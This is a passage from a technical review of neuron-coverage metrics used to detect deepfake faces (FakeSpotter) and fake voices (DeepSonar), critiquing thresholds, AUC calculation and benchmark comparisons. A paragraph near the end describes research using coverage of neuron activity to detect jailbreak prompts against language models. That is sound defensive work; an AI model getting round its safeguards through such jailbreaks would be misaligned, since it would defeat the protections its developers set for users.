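The same problem arises when one neuron is always more active than its neighbours. If one neuron in a layer of four has outputs near 10 and the other three have outputs near 1, the threshold is about 3.25. The active neuron adds one to nearly every count and the others rarely add anything, so the count hardly varies between faces. In *DeepGauge*, Ma and colleagues had objected to using the same threshold for neurons with different usual outputs. Giving each layer its own threshold accounts for differences between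 layers, but not for differences between neurons in the same layer.

### Rescaling a layer and responding more strongly

Multiplying all of a layer's outputs by the same positive number, for both the training images and new faces, has no effect on MNC. If every output in the worked example were ten times larger, the threshold would be 15 instead of 1.5, and the same neurons would exceed it. Adding a constant to every output has no effect either, since the average rises by the same amount. MNC therefore accounts for layers' different output ranges without DeepXplore's step of rescaling each layer for each input.

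The result is different if the response to only one face becomes stronger, because the threshold is already fixed and more neurons can cross it. Doubling face A's outputs gives (0, 4, 2, 8) and raises its MNC from 2 to 3, while halving them gives (0, 1, 0.5, 2) and lowers it to 1. When outputs are never negative, a uniformly stronger response never lowers the count, but it doesn't always raise it. Doubling face B's outputs to (6, 0, 4, 0) leaves its count at 2 because its other two neurons stay at zero.

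DeepXplore's rescaling removes this effect. It turns both the original and the doubled outputs for face A into (0, 0.5, 0.25, 1), so the same neurons are activated at any threshold. FakeSpotter keeps information about overall strength, which could help if fake faces tend to produce weaker or stronger responses than real ones. But it could also do harm, because a difference in lighting or contrast that makes a layer respond more strongly can change the count, even though it has nothing to do with forgery.

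The count also depends on whether one reads a neuron's output before or after ReLU. Wang and colleagues define the output as the result of the activation function, so they use the value after ReLU. But common implementations of ResNet50 treat ReLU as a separate layer, so a program that records only the convolutional layers may collect the values before it. Suppose the training outputs before ReLU were (−4, 1, 2, 5) and (−2, −1, 3, 1). After ReLU they are the same as in the worked example, but before ReLU their average is only 0.625. If face A's values before ReLU are (−1, 2, 1, 4), its count is then 3, not 2. Reading the values before ReLU can raise a count but never lower it, because the negative values reduce the threshold and leave the positive outputs unchanged.

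### A threshold step that doesn't match the formula

The algorithm printed in FakeSpotter computes a different threshold than the formula does. It divides the sum of a layer's outputs by |L|, where L is the set of monitored layers, whereas the formula divides by the number of neurons in the layer times the number of training images. The division by |L| appears in both the preprint and the conference version.

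In the worked example, the sum is 12. If the network had three monitored layers, the algorithm's threshold would be 12/3 = 4 instead of 1.5. Neither face A nor face B has an output above 4, so both would have a count of 0.

The discrepancy is much worse at a realistic size. In a network with 50 monitored layers, a layer of 1,000 neurons produces ten million outputs over 10,000 training images, and the algorithm's threshold is one fiftieth of their sum. If the outputs are never negative, at most 49 can exceed this threshold, since 50 outputs above it would add up to more than the total. Nearly every training image would have a count of 0 in this layer, and the classifier would have almost nothing to learn from.

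The step in the algorithm is most likely a misprint, and the formula, which agrees with the description in words, is the definition to use. One could also read the algorithm as starting a new sum for each image, but then the final threshold would depend only on the last training image, which makes little sense for a value meant to be an average over the training data.

### Counting feature maps

A more serious gap is that Wang and colleagues don't specify what counts as a neuron in a convolutional layer. Researchers use both of the conventions introduced earlier. *HarDNN* (2020), a study of how hardware errors affect image networks, and *Feature Map Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) treat a feature map as many neurons. *DeepTest* (2017), which tests networks for self-driving cars, treats a feature map as the output of one neuron and compares the map's average with the threshold.

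For MNC, the choice between counting positions and counting maps affects the count but not the threshold. All the maps in a layer are the same size, so the average of their averages equals the average over all positions. Suppose the threshold is 1.5 and a layer has two maps of four positions each, with values (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 0, 0). Three of the eight positions exceed the threshold, so the layer's MNC is 3 if each position counts as a neuron. Both maps have an average of 1, so the MNC is 0 if each map counts as a neuron.

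Counting positions also makes the result depend on how much of the picture triggers a response, so a larger face in the frame could raise it. Averaging each map instead can hide a strong response to a small flaw.

The neuron totals in the earlier version of FakeSpotter don't make clear whether it counts each feature map or each position in a map as a neuron. Wang and colleagues list 63,000 neurons for VGG-Face, which in that version has the VGG-16 architecture. That is far fewer than the 3.2 million positions in the first convolutional layer alone, but about four times the roughly 15,000 neurons that DeepXplore gets for all of VGG-16 by counting maps. Someone rebuilding the detector from the paper would have to choose a convention, and the choice could produce quite different layer-count vectors for the same faces.

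## How well FakeSpotter's counts detect fake faces

Layer counts are enough to detect many fake faces. In the 2020 conference version of FakeSpotter, Wang and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 90.6%, ranging from 98.6% on one image generator to 68.2% on a set of face-swap videos. Compression, blur, resizing and noise reduced the AUC by less than 4% on average. All these figures come from the detector's developers, and their experiments don't show how much of the accuracy comes from the counts and how much from the underlying face-recognition network.

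### The first version

The 2019 preprint used a support vector machine, a simple classifier that finds the flat boundary that best separates two classes. Wang and colleagues trained it on counts from each of three face-recognition networks. The fake faces came from PGGAN and StyleGAN, two generators that create whole faces. For comparison, the team also trained three ordinary image classifiers to label pictures directly as real or fake.

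| Detector | Accuracy | Test images (real / fake) | Accuracy of always answering "real" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 58.9% | 1,000 / 1,000 | 50% |
| VGG19 | 70.0% | 1,000 / 1,000 | 50% |
| ResNet50 | 70.1% | 1,000 / 1,000 | 50% |
| Counts from VGG-Face | 78.2% | 1,000 / 500 | 66.7% |
| Counts from OpenFace | 80.5% | 1,000 / 500 | 66.7% |
| Counts from FaceNet | 84.8% | 1,000 / 500 | 66.7% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the counts beat the deep image classifiers, but the two groups of detectors had different test sets. The counts' test set was easier to score well on because two thirds of its faces were real. A fairer comparison is how many fewer errors each detector makes than always answering "real" would on the same test set. ResNet50 makes 40% fewer, and the counts make 35% fewer with VGG-Face, 42% fewer with OpenFace and 54% fewer with FaceNet, so only FaceNet has a clear lead.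 This correction is rough because the preprint doesn't give separate error rates for real and fake faces.

The image classifiers may also have been weak baselines. Xception's accuracy of 58.9% is surprisingly low. *Towards Benchmarking and Evaluating Deepfake Detection* (2022) mentions another group that reached 96.1% with Xception, and treats even that as disappointing. The forgeries were different, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to raise doubts about how well the baseline was trained.

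The preprint also plots the counts for four fake faces, layer by layer, and the curves look similar. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that fake faces share a pattern. However, they didn't plot the counts for any real faces, whose curves might look the same.

At this stage, FakeSpotter offers only an argument for robustness, with no experiment. It argues that noise changes some pixels but not the content of a picture, so the activity of the neurons should stay much the same. But the traces of a forgery are also small details that don't change the content. A network that ignored all such details would be robust to noise but useless for detecting fakes. Only an experiment can show whether the counts respond to the traces and not to the noise.

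### Accuracy in the conference version

For the conference version, Wang and colleagues replaced the support vector machine with the five-layer classifier and took the counts from VGG-Face with the ResNet50 architecture. They also added edited faces, changed expressions and face swaps. The numbers of errors below are based on the assumption that each test used the standard set of 1,000 real and 1,000 fake faces.

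| Source of the fake faces | Accuracy | Errors in 2,000 faces |
|---|---|---|
| PGGAN (invented faces) | 98.6% | 28 |
| StyleGAN2 (invented faces, newer generator) | 91.9% | 162 |
| FaceForensics++ (manipulated videos) | 98.5% | 30 |
| DFDC (videos from Facebook's detection contest) | 68.2% | 636 |
| Average over all sets | 90.6% | 188 |

Accuracy averages about 92% on the sets not listed here, so DFDC is the outlier. Its 68.2% is too far above 50% to be luck, but a detector that gets nearly one face in three wrong isn't much use. If 100 of 10,000 uploaded faces were fake and the detector made errors equally often on real and fake ones, then at 68.2% accuracy it would catch about 68 of the fakes and wrongly flag about 3,150 real faces. At the 91.9% it reached on StyleGAN2, it would catch about 92 fakes and still wrongly flag about 800 real faces.

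Other detectors also did worse on newer datasets. *Celeb-DF* (2019), which introduced a dataset of face-swap videos of celebrities, compared existing detectors on older and newer datasets. Their average AUC was around 80% on the older ones, which include face swaps from FaceForensics++, and below 70% on the newer ones, which include DFDC. Some detectors were nearly perfect on the older datasets. FakeSpotter's 98.5% on FaceForensics++ is therefore less impressive than it looks, and its weak result on DFDC is less unusual. *Celeb-DF++* (2025) describes all of these datasets as made with early deepfake methods, often with little variety in the types of forgery.

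Wang and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each source of fakes. The 98.6% therefore measures how well a classifier trained on PGGAN faces recognises other PGGAN faces, not how well it would do on StyleGAN2 faces. Using different people in the training and test sets was sensible because it stops the classifier from succeeding by remembering faces, but the classifier can still learn the quirks of one generator.

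The detector could also learn differences that have nothing to do with forgery. If the real photographs had been compressed and the generated ones hadn't, it could score well by recognising compression. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), later analysis found that differences in compression and resolution distort the results on GenImage, a benchmark with millions of images. The same problem could arise with FakeSpotter, because its invented faces come straight from generators and its real ones come from photo collections.

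### AUC and accuracy almost coincide

The AUC figures in the conference version are oddly almost the same as the accuracies, both for FakeSpotter and for the detector it was compared with. In all 16 cases, the AUC equals the average of the share of fake faces labelled correctly and the share of real faces labelled correctly.

A normal AUC uses the detector's scores and has no particular reason to match these shares. An AUC calculated from the final yes-or-no labels must match them. Let a be the share of fake faces labelled "fake" and b the share of real faces labelled "real". Now draw one fake and one real face at random:

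- The fake face ranks higher if both labels are correct, which has probability ab.
- The two faces tie if they get the same label, which has probability a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b. A tie counts as half.

Adding these up gives

AUC = ab + ½[a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b] = (a + b)/2

With equal numbers of real and fake faces, (a + b)/2 is also the accuracy. So, judging by the numbers, Wang and colleagues probably calculated AUC from labels.

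Calculating AUC from labels instead of scores often understates how well a detector ranks faces. The ten files scored in the first section had an AUC of 0.88. If we keep only their labels at a threshold of 0.50, four of the five forged files and four of the five real ones are labeled correctly, and the AUC drops to 0.80. Using labels would put FakeSpotter at a disadvantage against detectors whose AUC comes from scores.

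### Comparisons with other detectors

The main comparison is with AutoGAN, a detector by Zhang, Karaman and Chang. It looks for traces of upsampling, the step in which a generator enlarges a small grid of values into a full picture. FakeSpotter had the higher average accuracy, but part of its lead comes from sets on which AutoGAN failed completely.

On DFDC, AutoGAN labelled every face "real" and scored 50%. On faces to which the editing program STGAN had added a smile, it labelled every face "fake" and also scored 50%. Random guessing would score about the same, so outscoring AutoGAN on these two sets only shows that a detector does better than chance.

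AutoGAN may have learned something useful even if it gave every face the same label. Its scores might have ranked real and fake faces fairly well but all fallen on the same side of the threshold, as in the earlier example where compression halved the scores. An AUC computed from the scores would show this, but one computed from the labels would be 0.5 however well the scores ranked the faces. AutoGAN might have compared better with a new threshold for each set.

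The published error rates are needed to tell whether AutoGAN's constant answers were "real" or "fake", and the results are labelled a little confusingly. Recall usually means the share of fakes that a detector catches, so recall and the false negative rate should add up to 1. In these results, recall and the false positive rate add up to 1 instead. The recall figures apparently describe real faces, while the error rates treat "fake" as the positive answer.

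Wang and colleagues also tested FakeSpotter on the second version of the Celeb-DF dataset, where it reached an AUC of 66.8%. They compared this with results the dataset's makers had published for other detectors. For context, *Learning Self-Consistency for Deepfake Detection* (2020) lists AUCs for single video frames on the same dataset.

| Detector | AUC on Celeb-DF v2 |
|---|---|
| Xception, trained on uncompressed videos | 48.2% |
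| DSP-FWA | 64.6% |
| Xception, trained on heavily compressed videos | 65.5% |
| FakeSpotter | 66.8% |
| Masi and colleagues | 73.4% |
| PCL + I2G | 81.8% |

FakeSpotter scored slightly higher than the best older detectors, but PCL + I2G, the method introduced in *Learning Self-Consistency for Deepfake Detection*, soon beat it by 15 points. Xception gained 17 points from training on compressed videos, so differences in training data could easily account for FakeSpotter's 1.3-point lead over the better version of Xception. The other detectors in the table also trained on FaceForensics++ and were tested on a new dataset, so FakeSpotter had an easier task if it trained on faces from Celeb-DF.

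On the other hand, the 66.8% may be too low if it was also computed from labels. Suppose the scores of real and fake faces followed two bell curves of equal width, with the threshold halfway between them. A label-based AUC of 66.8% would then correspond to a score-based AUC of about 73%. That would make FakeSpotter about as good as Masi and colleagues' detector, but still well behind PCL + I2G.

### Compression, blur, resizing and noise

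The conference version of FakeSpotter added "robust" to the title and replaced the earlier argument with an experiment. Wang and colleagues applied four kinds of change to the faces, each at five intensities, and measured the AUC again. The AUC fell by less than 3.77% on average.

This is a good result, and it is evidence against the worry about compression. A detector that relied only on traces of compression to tell real faces from fake ones should do much worse once both are heavily compressed.

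What the robustness result means depends on how Wang and colleagues calculated the AUC. As the earlier compression example showed, an AUC calculated from scores can stay stable despite many new errors that would lower one calculated from predicted labels. If they used labels here too, the result is more informative than an ordinary AUC would be, because it shows how a detector performs when its threshold is left unchanged. In that case, average accuracy would fall from 90.6% to no less than about 87%. The error rate would rise from 9.4% to as much as 13.2%, which means up to 40% more errors.

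An average over five intensities can also hide a large loss at the strongest one. For example, losses of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 11 points average 3.6. A social network's operator needs to know the loss at the compression level the network applies, which the average doesn't show.

The blur test was mild because Wang and colleagues kept the blur to a neighbourhood of 3 × 3 pixels. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and the pixels around it. They increased the blur by raising the standard deviation, which spreads the weight more evenly over the nine pixels. The central pixel has 20% of the weight at a standard deviation of 1 and 12% at 3, which is close to the minimum of 11% it would have if all nine pixels counted equally. Raising the standard deviation beyond about 3 therefore hardly changes the image, and stronger blur would require a larger neighbourhood.

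The experiment didn't cover adversarial changes. In the 2019 preprint, Wang and colleagues thought that these would hardly affect FakeSpotter, since it uses the neurons in every layer. In the conference version, they accepted that adversarial noise could be used to evade it. The counts offer no obvious protection, because a small change can move a neuron's output across the threshold if it is already close. Face C in the previous section had outputs of 1.2, 1.7, 0 and 1.3 and a threshold of 1.5. Raising the 1.2 by slightly more than 0.3 and the 1.3 by slightly more than 0.2 would change its count from 1 to 3.

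### Counts or face-recognition features

FakeSpotter combines a network already trained on faces with a method of summarising the network's activity. Its accuracy could come mostly from the network, in which case another summary might work as well or better. Testing this would require keeping the network and classifier the same and changing only the summary.

The most obvious alternative to the counts is the output of the network's final layer, a list of numbers used to tell people apart. Wang and colleagues contrast their method with using this output, but neither version of FakeSpotter includes an experiment that trains the same classifier on it. They point out that face-recognition systems fail to spot fake faces, but those systems are trained to identify people. A classifier trained on their features to label faces as real or fake could do much better.

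Another useful alternative would be each layer's average output for the face. Like MNC, it gives one number per layer, but without a threshold or counting. If it worked equally well, the idea of activated neurons, which FakeSpotter takes from software testing, would add nothing. One could also keep the counts but set the threshold at zero or the median, to see whether using the average as the threshold matters.

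The first version's comparison with image classifiers doesn't answer these questions, because VGG-Face counts and a ResNet50 trained on pixels differ in architecture, earlier training, final classifier and test sets. The comparison with AutoGAN has much the same problem.

Across the three face-recognition networks in FakeSpotter's first version, accuracy rose with the number of monitored layers, from 78.2% with 19 layers to 80.5% with 38 and 84.8% with 48. It didn't follow the number of neurons, since OpenFace had the fewest and came second in accuracy. We'd expect this if each extra count gave the classifier a little more information, but the evidence is weak because there are only three networks and they also differ in how well they represent faces.

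The experiments show that MNC's counts can preserve enough information to be useful, which the definition of MNC leaves open. The detector could not have reached 98.6% accuracy on PGGAN faces if counting had removed nearly all the relevant differences. We can't tell whether the errors on StyleGAN2 and DFDC occurred because counting discarded the relevant information or because the network's activity never contained it.

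### Independent tests

As of October 2026, no independent group seems to have published a re-test of FakeSpotter. Surveys do mention it, and *Deepfake Generation and Detection* (2024), for example, lists it among methods that learn patterns from large datasets.

Independent tests of other detectors give reason for caution about results that only a detector's makers have measured. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (2025) tested detectors with nearly perfect scores on existing datasets against newer and more realistic forgeries. According to a summary of the paper, fewer than half reached an AUC above 60%, and the worst scored 50%. Simple changes such as JPEG compression made a significant difference. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* reports similar results on deepfakes shared on social media in 2024. Open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC, which would take a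 nearly perfect detector down to about chance. FakeSpotter might have held up better than these detectors, but we can't know that from its 2020 results.

Re-testing an old detector is difficult without its code and trained weights. *SoK* (2024), a comparison of 16 detectors, included only open-source ones with pretrained models because training conditions are hard to replicate. *Towards Benchmarking and Evaluating Deepfake Detection* rebuilt several detectors and matched or beat most of the published results. Its version of Face X-ray reached an AUC of 99.4%, against a published 99.17%, but its version of Xception fell short of the published result. Anyone rebuilding FakeSpotter from the paper would also have to correct the misprinted threshold and decide what counts as a neuron. If the rebuilt detector did badly, it would be hard to know whether the method or one of those decisions was the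 cause.

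## The same count applied to fake voices in DeepSonar

Six of FakeSpotter's seven developers also worked on DeepSonar, a detector of fake voices, and reused the layer count there under another name. *DeepSonar* compares the count with a second way of summarising each layer, which FakeSpotter did not do. The second summary did far better on the largest of three datasets. However, the team ran its noise tests only on that summary, so we learn little about how robust the count is.

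### Two summaries of a layer

DeepSonar uses the same design as FakeSpotter but replaces the face-recognition network with a speaker-recognition network, which identifies who is talking. The fake voices come from text-to-speech programs, which read out written text, and from voice conversion, which makes one person's recording sound like another person.

The first summary is the average count neuron (ACN). Its two formulas are the ones Wang and colleagues gave for MNC, with different letters and with recordings in place of faces. ACN therefore counts neurons above the same kind of layer average as MNC, and has the same properties.

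The second summary, top-k activated neuron (TKAN), has no threshold. It passes the raw values of the k largest outputs in each layer to the classifier. The team set k to 5, so each layer contributes five numbers instead of one.

Faces A and B from the earlier worked example both had a count of 2, with layer outputs of (0, 2, 1, 4) and (3, 0, 2, 0). With k = 2, the top-k feature is (4, 2) for A and (3, 2) for B, so a classifier can use it to tell them apart. If the values are in order of size, the feature doesn't show which neurons produced them. For example, outputs of (4, 1, 2, 0) would also give (4, 2). DeepGauge's top-k coverage instead records which neurons reach the top k and ignores their values.

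### Three datasets

| Dataset | Source of the fake voices | Source of the real voices | Real / fake recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoR (English) | Seven text-to-speech systems, some from Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Speech datasets, TED talks, YouTube | 26,941 / 26,927 |
| Sprocket-VC (English) | One open-source voice-conversion tool | Two voice-conversion contests | 3,132 / 3,456 |
| MC-TTS (Mandarin) | Baidu's text-to-speech system | Recorded lectures | 6,000 / 6,026 |

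The team built the second and third datasets itself. It used 60% of each dataset for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

FoR is probably the most informative of the three datasets because its voices come from many sources. In Sprocket-VC, a detector only has to learn the flaws of one tool. MC-TTS has a more serious problem, since the fake voices read ancient Chinese poems while the real ones give lectures. A detector could do well by distinguishing poetry from lecturing, or a clean signal from the sound of a lecture hall, without learning anything about forgery.

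### Accuracy of the two summaries

| Dataset | Count (ACN) | Five largest values (TKAN) |
|---|---|---|
| FoR | 89.27% | 99.98% |
| Sprocket-VC | 99.89% | 100% |
| MC-TTS | 99.75% | 100% |
| Average | 96.3% | 99.99% |

On the two smaller datasets, both summaries are too close to perfect for a useful comparison. The FoR test set has about 10,800 recordings, so the count made roughly 1,160 errors there and the top-k feature made about two. The count labelled 11.9% of the real voices as fake and 9.5% of the fake ones as real.

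The abstract of *DeepSonar* gives an average accuracy of 98.1%, which is not the accuracy of either method. It is the average of all six results:

(89.27 + 99.98 + 99.89 + 100 + 99.75 + 100) / 6 = 98.1

The count alone averages 96.3% when each dataset has equal weight. Weighting the datasets by their number of recordings would lower that average to about 92%, because FoR supplies almost three quarters of the recordings. The published equal error rate of about 2% also mixes the methods, and the count alone has an average equal error rate of 4.1%.

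Like FakeSpotter, DeepSonar appears to calculate its AUC figures from final labels instead of scores. For the count on FoR, the two error rates average 10.7% and the AUC is 0.893, exactly what the label-based formula gives.

DeepSonar also compares the top-k feature with an older detector by AlBadawy, Lyu and Farid, which looks for unusual correlations between the frequencies in a recording. The older detector's accuracy averaged 66.4% on the three datasets, while the top-k feature's was 100% after rounding. The figures published for the older detector are slightly inconsistent, but not by enough to change which method did better. Its stated accuracy on MC-TTS is 62.6%, but its error rates imply about 69%, given nearly equal numbers of real and fake voices.

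### What the comparison can and can't explain

FakeSpotter's experiments did not show whether its errors arose because the counts discarded useful information or because the network's activity never contained it. For the voices in FoR, the count and the top-k feature summarized the same network's activity on the same recordings, and were given to classifiers with the same architecture. The top-k feature allowed almost perfect classification, so the activity contained enough information to separate the real voices from the fake ones, and the count lost some of it.

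We can't tell which part of the count was to blame, though, because the two summaries differ in several ways. The top-k feature selects a fixed number of neurons and keeps their values, while the count includes every neuron above the average and reduces each neuron's value to active or inactive. The top-k feature also gives the classifier five times as many numbers.

Two more experiments would separate these explanations. The first would set k = 1, so that the top-k feature had one number per layer, like the count. Any remaining advantage couldn't then come from the length of the vector. The second would replace the count with the average value of the neurons above the mean threshold. This is also one number per layer, and it selects neurons the way FakeSpotter does but keeps information about their strength. If it did as well as the top-k feature, the problem would be discarding the values,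 not using the mean as a threshold.

The team does offer one piece of evidence that selecting neurons helps. It plotted recordings with t-SNE, which arranges complicated data on a flat map so that similar items lie close together. Real and fake voices formed several fairly separate clusters when the team plotted the raw activity of all the neurons, and two clusters, one real and one fake, when it plotted the top-k feature. But t-SNE maps can exaggerate or hide the gaps between groups, and the team didn't test how accurate a classifier trained on the raw activity would be.

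### The noise tests

The team tested the robustness of only the top-k feature, using 500 real and 500 fake voices from FoR's test set. They altered the voices in 15 ways. Three changed the signal itself, and the other twelve added everyday sounds at five levels of loudness.

| Change | Average loss in AUC |
|---|---|
| Resampling (a slightly different number of samples per second) | None |
| Speed, from 0.5 to 1.4 times the original | Less than 5% |
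| Pitch, up to four semitones higher or lower | Less than 15% |
| Breathing, laughing, mouse clicks, typing, clock ticks | Less than 10% |
| Footsteps | Nearly 20% |
| Engine, thunderstorm | Less than 7% |
| Fireworks, trains | Less than 18% |
| Wind, rain | Nearly 25% |

The worst losses are serious, since a 25% loss lowers the top-k feature's AUC from almost 1 to about 0.75. If the AUC again came from labels, this means roughly 250 errors in 1,000 recordings, up from almost none. Wind and rain are also ordinary outdoor sounds, so a forger could add them without arousing suspicion. The pitch result matters less because the team found that shifts of more than two semitones made the words hard to understand.

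The averages for speed and pitch may understate the losses. Each change had five settings, one of which left the recording unchanged. If the average included that setting, a 15% loss for pitch would be almost 19% over the other four.

The loudness of the noise is also unclear. *DeepSonar* measures it by the signal-to-noise ratio, where a higher number means less noise, and found that detection remained good in wind and similar noise above a ratio of 35. The usual formula is 20 log(signal/noise), using the average strength of each, but the paper's formula squares both strengths first, which doubles the result. A ratio of 35 means that the noise is about 1/56 as strong as the voice by the usual formula, or about 1/7.5 as strong by the printed one. Good detection would be much more impressive with the louder noise.

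Whichever formula the team used, the test doesn't show that the mean-threshold count is robust. The same noise can affect the two summaries quite differently. Suppose noise adds 0.4 to every output in a layer with outputs (0, 2, 1, 4) and a threshold of 1.5. The two largest values rise to 4.4 and 2.4, but the count stays at 2. If the noise adds 0.6 instead, the third neuron reaches 1.6 and the count rises to 3. In a real layer, many neurons might cross the threshold together. The only published test of the count's robustness is therefore the one on faces in FakeSpotter.

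### No independent re-test

As of October 2026, no independent group seems to have published a re-test of DeepSonar either. Liu and Tan (2022) compared several voice detectors in *Human or Not*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference. They wanted to include DeepSonar but couldn't find an open-source implementation, and its developers didn't reply to them. They list its accuracy as 100%, which is the top-k result, and omit the count's 89%.

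Liu and Tan ran 5,400 real recordings from FoR through public implementations of three other detectors, choosing recordings that the detectors' developers hadn't used in their papers. The detector by AlBadawy, Lyu and Farid wrongly labelled 67.7% of them fake, Deep4SNet 66.6% and RawNet2 94.4%, although all three had good published results. DeepSonar's top-k feature had a false positive rate of 0.02% on FoR, but it had trained on other recordings from FoR, so the gap could reflect familiarity with the dataset as much as the quality of the detector. Poor generalization is common among audio detectors, according to *Where are we in audio deepfake detection?* (2024), which introduces a benchmark called SONAR that is unrelated to DeepSonar.

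### Later detectors that use activation coverage

Detecting unusual inputs is still a minor part of coverage research. The survey by Guo and colleagues lists the three main uses of coverage as generating tests, choosing among them and judging whether they are adequate. A few later detectors build on the idea of using coverage for detection, but FakeSpotter's mean threshold doesn't seem to have become common among them.

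The most developed is Neuron Activation Coverage (NAC), which Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, designed to detect out-of-distribution inputs. These are inputs unlike the network's training data, such as a sketch given to a network that has only seen photographs. Their method works in four steps:

1. Multiply each neuron's output by a gradient that measures how much the neuron affects the network's confidence in its answer, and squeeze the result into the range from 0 to 1. This is the neuron's state.
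2. Run ordinary training images through the network and record how often each neuron is in each state, as a probability density.
3. For a new input, give each neuron the score min(density, r)/r, where r is the density that counts as full coverage. With r = 2, a state with a density of 0.5 scores 0.25, and any state with a density of 2 or more scores 1.
4. Average the scores in each layer and add up the layers. A total below a chosen cutoff marks the input as out-of-distribution.

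NAC measures how familiar each neuron's state is, while MNC only records whether its output is above the layer's average. If one neuron is unexpectedly inactive and another unexpectedly active, the two changes can cancel out in MNC, but both lower the NAC score. Liu and colleagues argue that on/off thresholds discard valuable detail about how a neuron's values are distributed. The FoR result agrees with this, though the tasks were different. NAC also computes its scores without examples of abnormal inputs, whereas FakeSpotter and DeepSonar train their classifiers on labelled fakes.

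In one test, the ordinary inputs were CIFAR-10 images, small photographs of ten kinds of object, and the abnormal ones were digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. NAC's average AUC was 94.6%, compared with 93.5% for the next best method. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, NAC averaged 87.0% against 82.9%, but it reached only 73.1% when the abnormal inputs were scenes, behind nine of the twelve other methods listed. None of these tests used forged faces or voices. A good forgery resembles ordinary input, so it could be much harder to detect this way than a handwritten digit among photographs.

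Liu and colleagues also tested which parts of their method mattered. On a large set of photographs, they set the cutoff to accept 95% of the ordinary images and measured how many abnormal ones got through. With the neurons' raw outputs, 35.7% did, and weighting the outputs by the gradient cut this to 16.6%. Much of NAC's success therefore comes from accounting for how each neuron affects the answer, which neither MNC nor DeepSonar's top-k feature does. Using more layers also helped. On CIFAR-100, the AUC rose from 58.4% with only the last group of layers to 85.3% with the group before it added, which gives some support to FakeSpotter's idea of monitoring the whole network.

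Two related methods alter the neurons' outputs. ReAct caps very large outputs, which makes ordinary and abnormal inputs easier to separate but can reduce the network's accuracy at its original task. LINe estimates which neurons matter most and then limits their outputs. Like FakeSpotter, it sorts neurons into active and inactive, but Liu and colleagues don't describe its threshold as a layer average.

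*Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies coverage to language models. It uses neuron activity to recognise jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers its developers trained it to refuse. The detector distinguished jailbreaks from normal prompts with an average accuracy of 93.6%, and could do so as soon as the model produced its first token (a word or piece of a word). The criteria studied include DeepXplore's neuron coverage and DeepGauge's top-k coverage, but apparently not a threshold set at each layer's mean.

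## Whether test sets with higher coverage find more failures

Guo and colleagues found that coverage research assumes that exercising more of a network exposes more errors. Under this assumption, a tester could use coverage as a measure, to choose the better of two test sets, or as a target, raising it on purpose to improve a test set. In 2020, one group of researchers tested coverage as a target and another tested it as a measure, and neither found much support for plain neuron coverage.

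### Raising coverage on purpose

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested coverage as a target in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They used eight networks, of which four classify handwritten digits, two classify small colour photographs and two steer a car. They started each test set with 100 images spread evenly over the classes, then used an adversarial attack, either PGD or CW, to alter the images to make the network answer wrongly.

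Ordinary attacks hardly change coverage, so the team gave the attack an extra goal. In the version for CW, the attack minimises

(attack loss) + (size of the change) + λ × (unevenness of each layer's outputs)

The attack loss falls as the network moves towards a wrong answer. In a layer of four neurons, outputs of (4, 0, 0, 0) are as uneven as possible and (1, 1, 1, 1) are perfectly even. Making the outputs more even activates inactive neurons, which tends to raise coverage. The team varied λ from 0 to 100,000 and produced 2,095 test sets.

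The method usually raised coverage. At a threshold of 0.2, the average increase was 17% of the original value, and coverage on one digit classifier went from 61% to about 99% at best. On one of the driving networks, though, coverage at a threshold of 0.75 fell by an average of 16%.

The team then correlated coverage with three things a tester might want: failures found, realistic images and a balanced mix of predicted classes. Each row below covers 64 correlations, and "strong" means at least 0.7.

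| Desired property | Strong and in the hoped-for direction | In the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|
| More failures found | 2 | 33 |
| More realistic images | 1 | 44 |
| More balanced predictions | 3 | 21 |

The two strong correlations between coverage and failures, 0.76 and 0.75, came from the same digit classifier under the CW attack. Under PGD, the same network at the same thresholds gave −0.16 and −0.10. Eight of the 64 correlations are missing, probably because the attack succeeded on every image, so the number of failures didn't vary.

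Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that higher coverage leads to fewer failures, but the correlations seem to show no consistent relationship. Averaged over the networks, the correlation is within 0.1 of zero for seven of the eight combinations of attack and threshold. Only CW at a threshold of 0 has a clearly negative correlation, at −0.38.

The better evidence of harm is that the attack's success rate fell as λ rose, from 65% at λ = 0 to 53% at λ = 1 and 35% at λ = 100,000. But adding a second goal usually makes an attack worse at its first. The fall therefore shows that an attack finds fewer failures when it also optimizes for coverage, as happened in DeepXplore, but it doesn't show that inputs with high coverage are less likely to fail. The team similarly warns against using coverage as the objective but says it doesn't consider coverage useless.

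### Realism and balance

A failure matters less if the input could never occur. To measure realism, the team borrowed two scores from research on image generators. The Inception Score is high when a separate classifier recognises one clear object in each image and different objects across the set. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) uses features from that classifier to compare the altered images with the originals. A lower FID means the two sets are more alike. The team left the digits out of this measurement because they aren't natural images.

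The results for the Inception Score were mixed, and those for FID were less favorable to coverage. The team writes that higher coverage "invariably" increased FID, but this is an overstatement, since 8 of the 32 published correlations are negative. Six of the 24 positive correlations are strong, up to 0.97, while none of the negative ones are. In one pair of test sets, the first had 29% coverage and an FID of 0.10, and the second had 33% coverage, an FID of 2.96 and visibly more distorted images.

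The team also examined test sets from DeepXplore and from DeepTest, the program for testing self-driving cars. Many of the driving images had turned completely white but were still labeled with their original steering angles. Nobody could steer from a white image, so we can't learn anything about the network from a wrong angle there.

For balance, the team used a score from ecology:

balance = −(sum of pₖ log pₖ over all classes) / log C

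Here pₖ is the share of predictions that go to class k, and C is the number of classes. The score is 1 if every class gets the same share and 0 if one class gets every prediction. The team reports that raising coverage made the predictions more biased, but the average correlation between coverage and balance was slightly positive for both attacks at every threshold. Trying to raise coverage can therefore bias the predictions, but it does not regularly do so.

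A separate experiment shows how the bias can arise. The team altered 30 correctly classified images of each digit to raise coverage by about 40%. The network then labelled 45% of the images "8", although only 10% of the originals were eights. Images of an 8 tend to activate more neurons than images of other digits, so the attack could raise coverage by making other digits resemble an 8.

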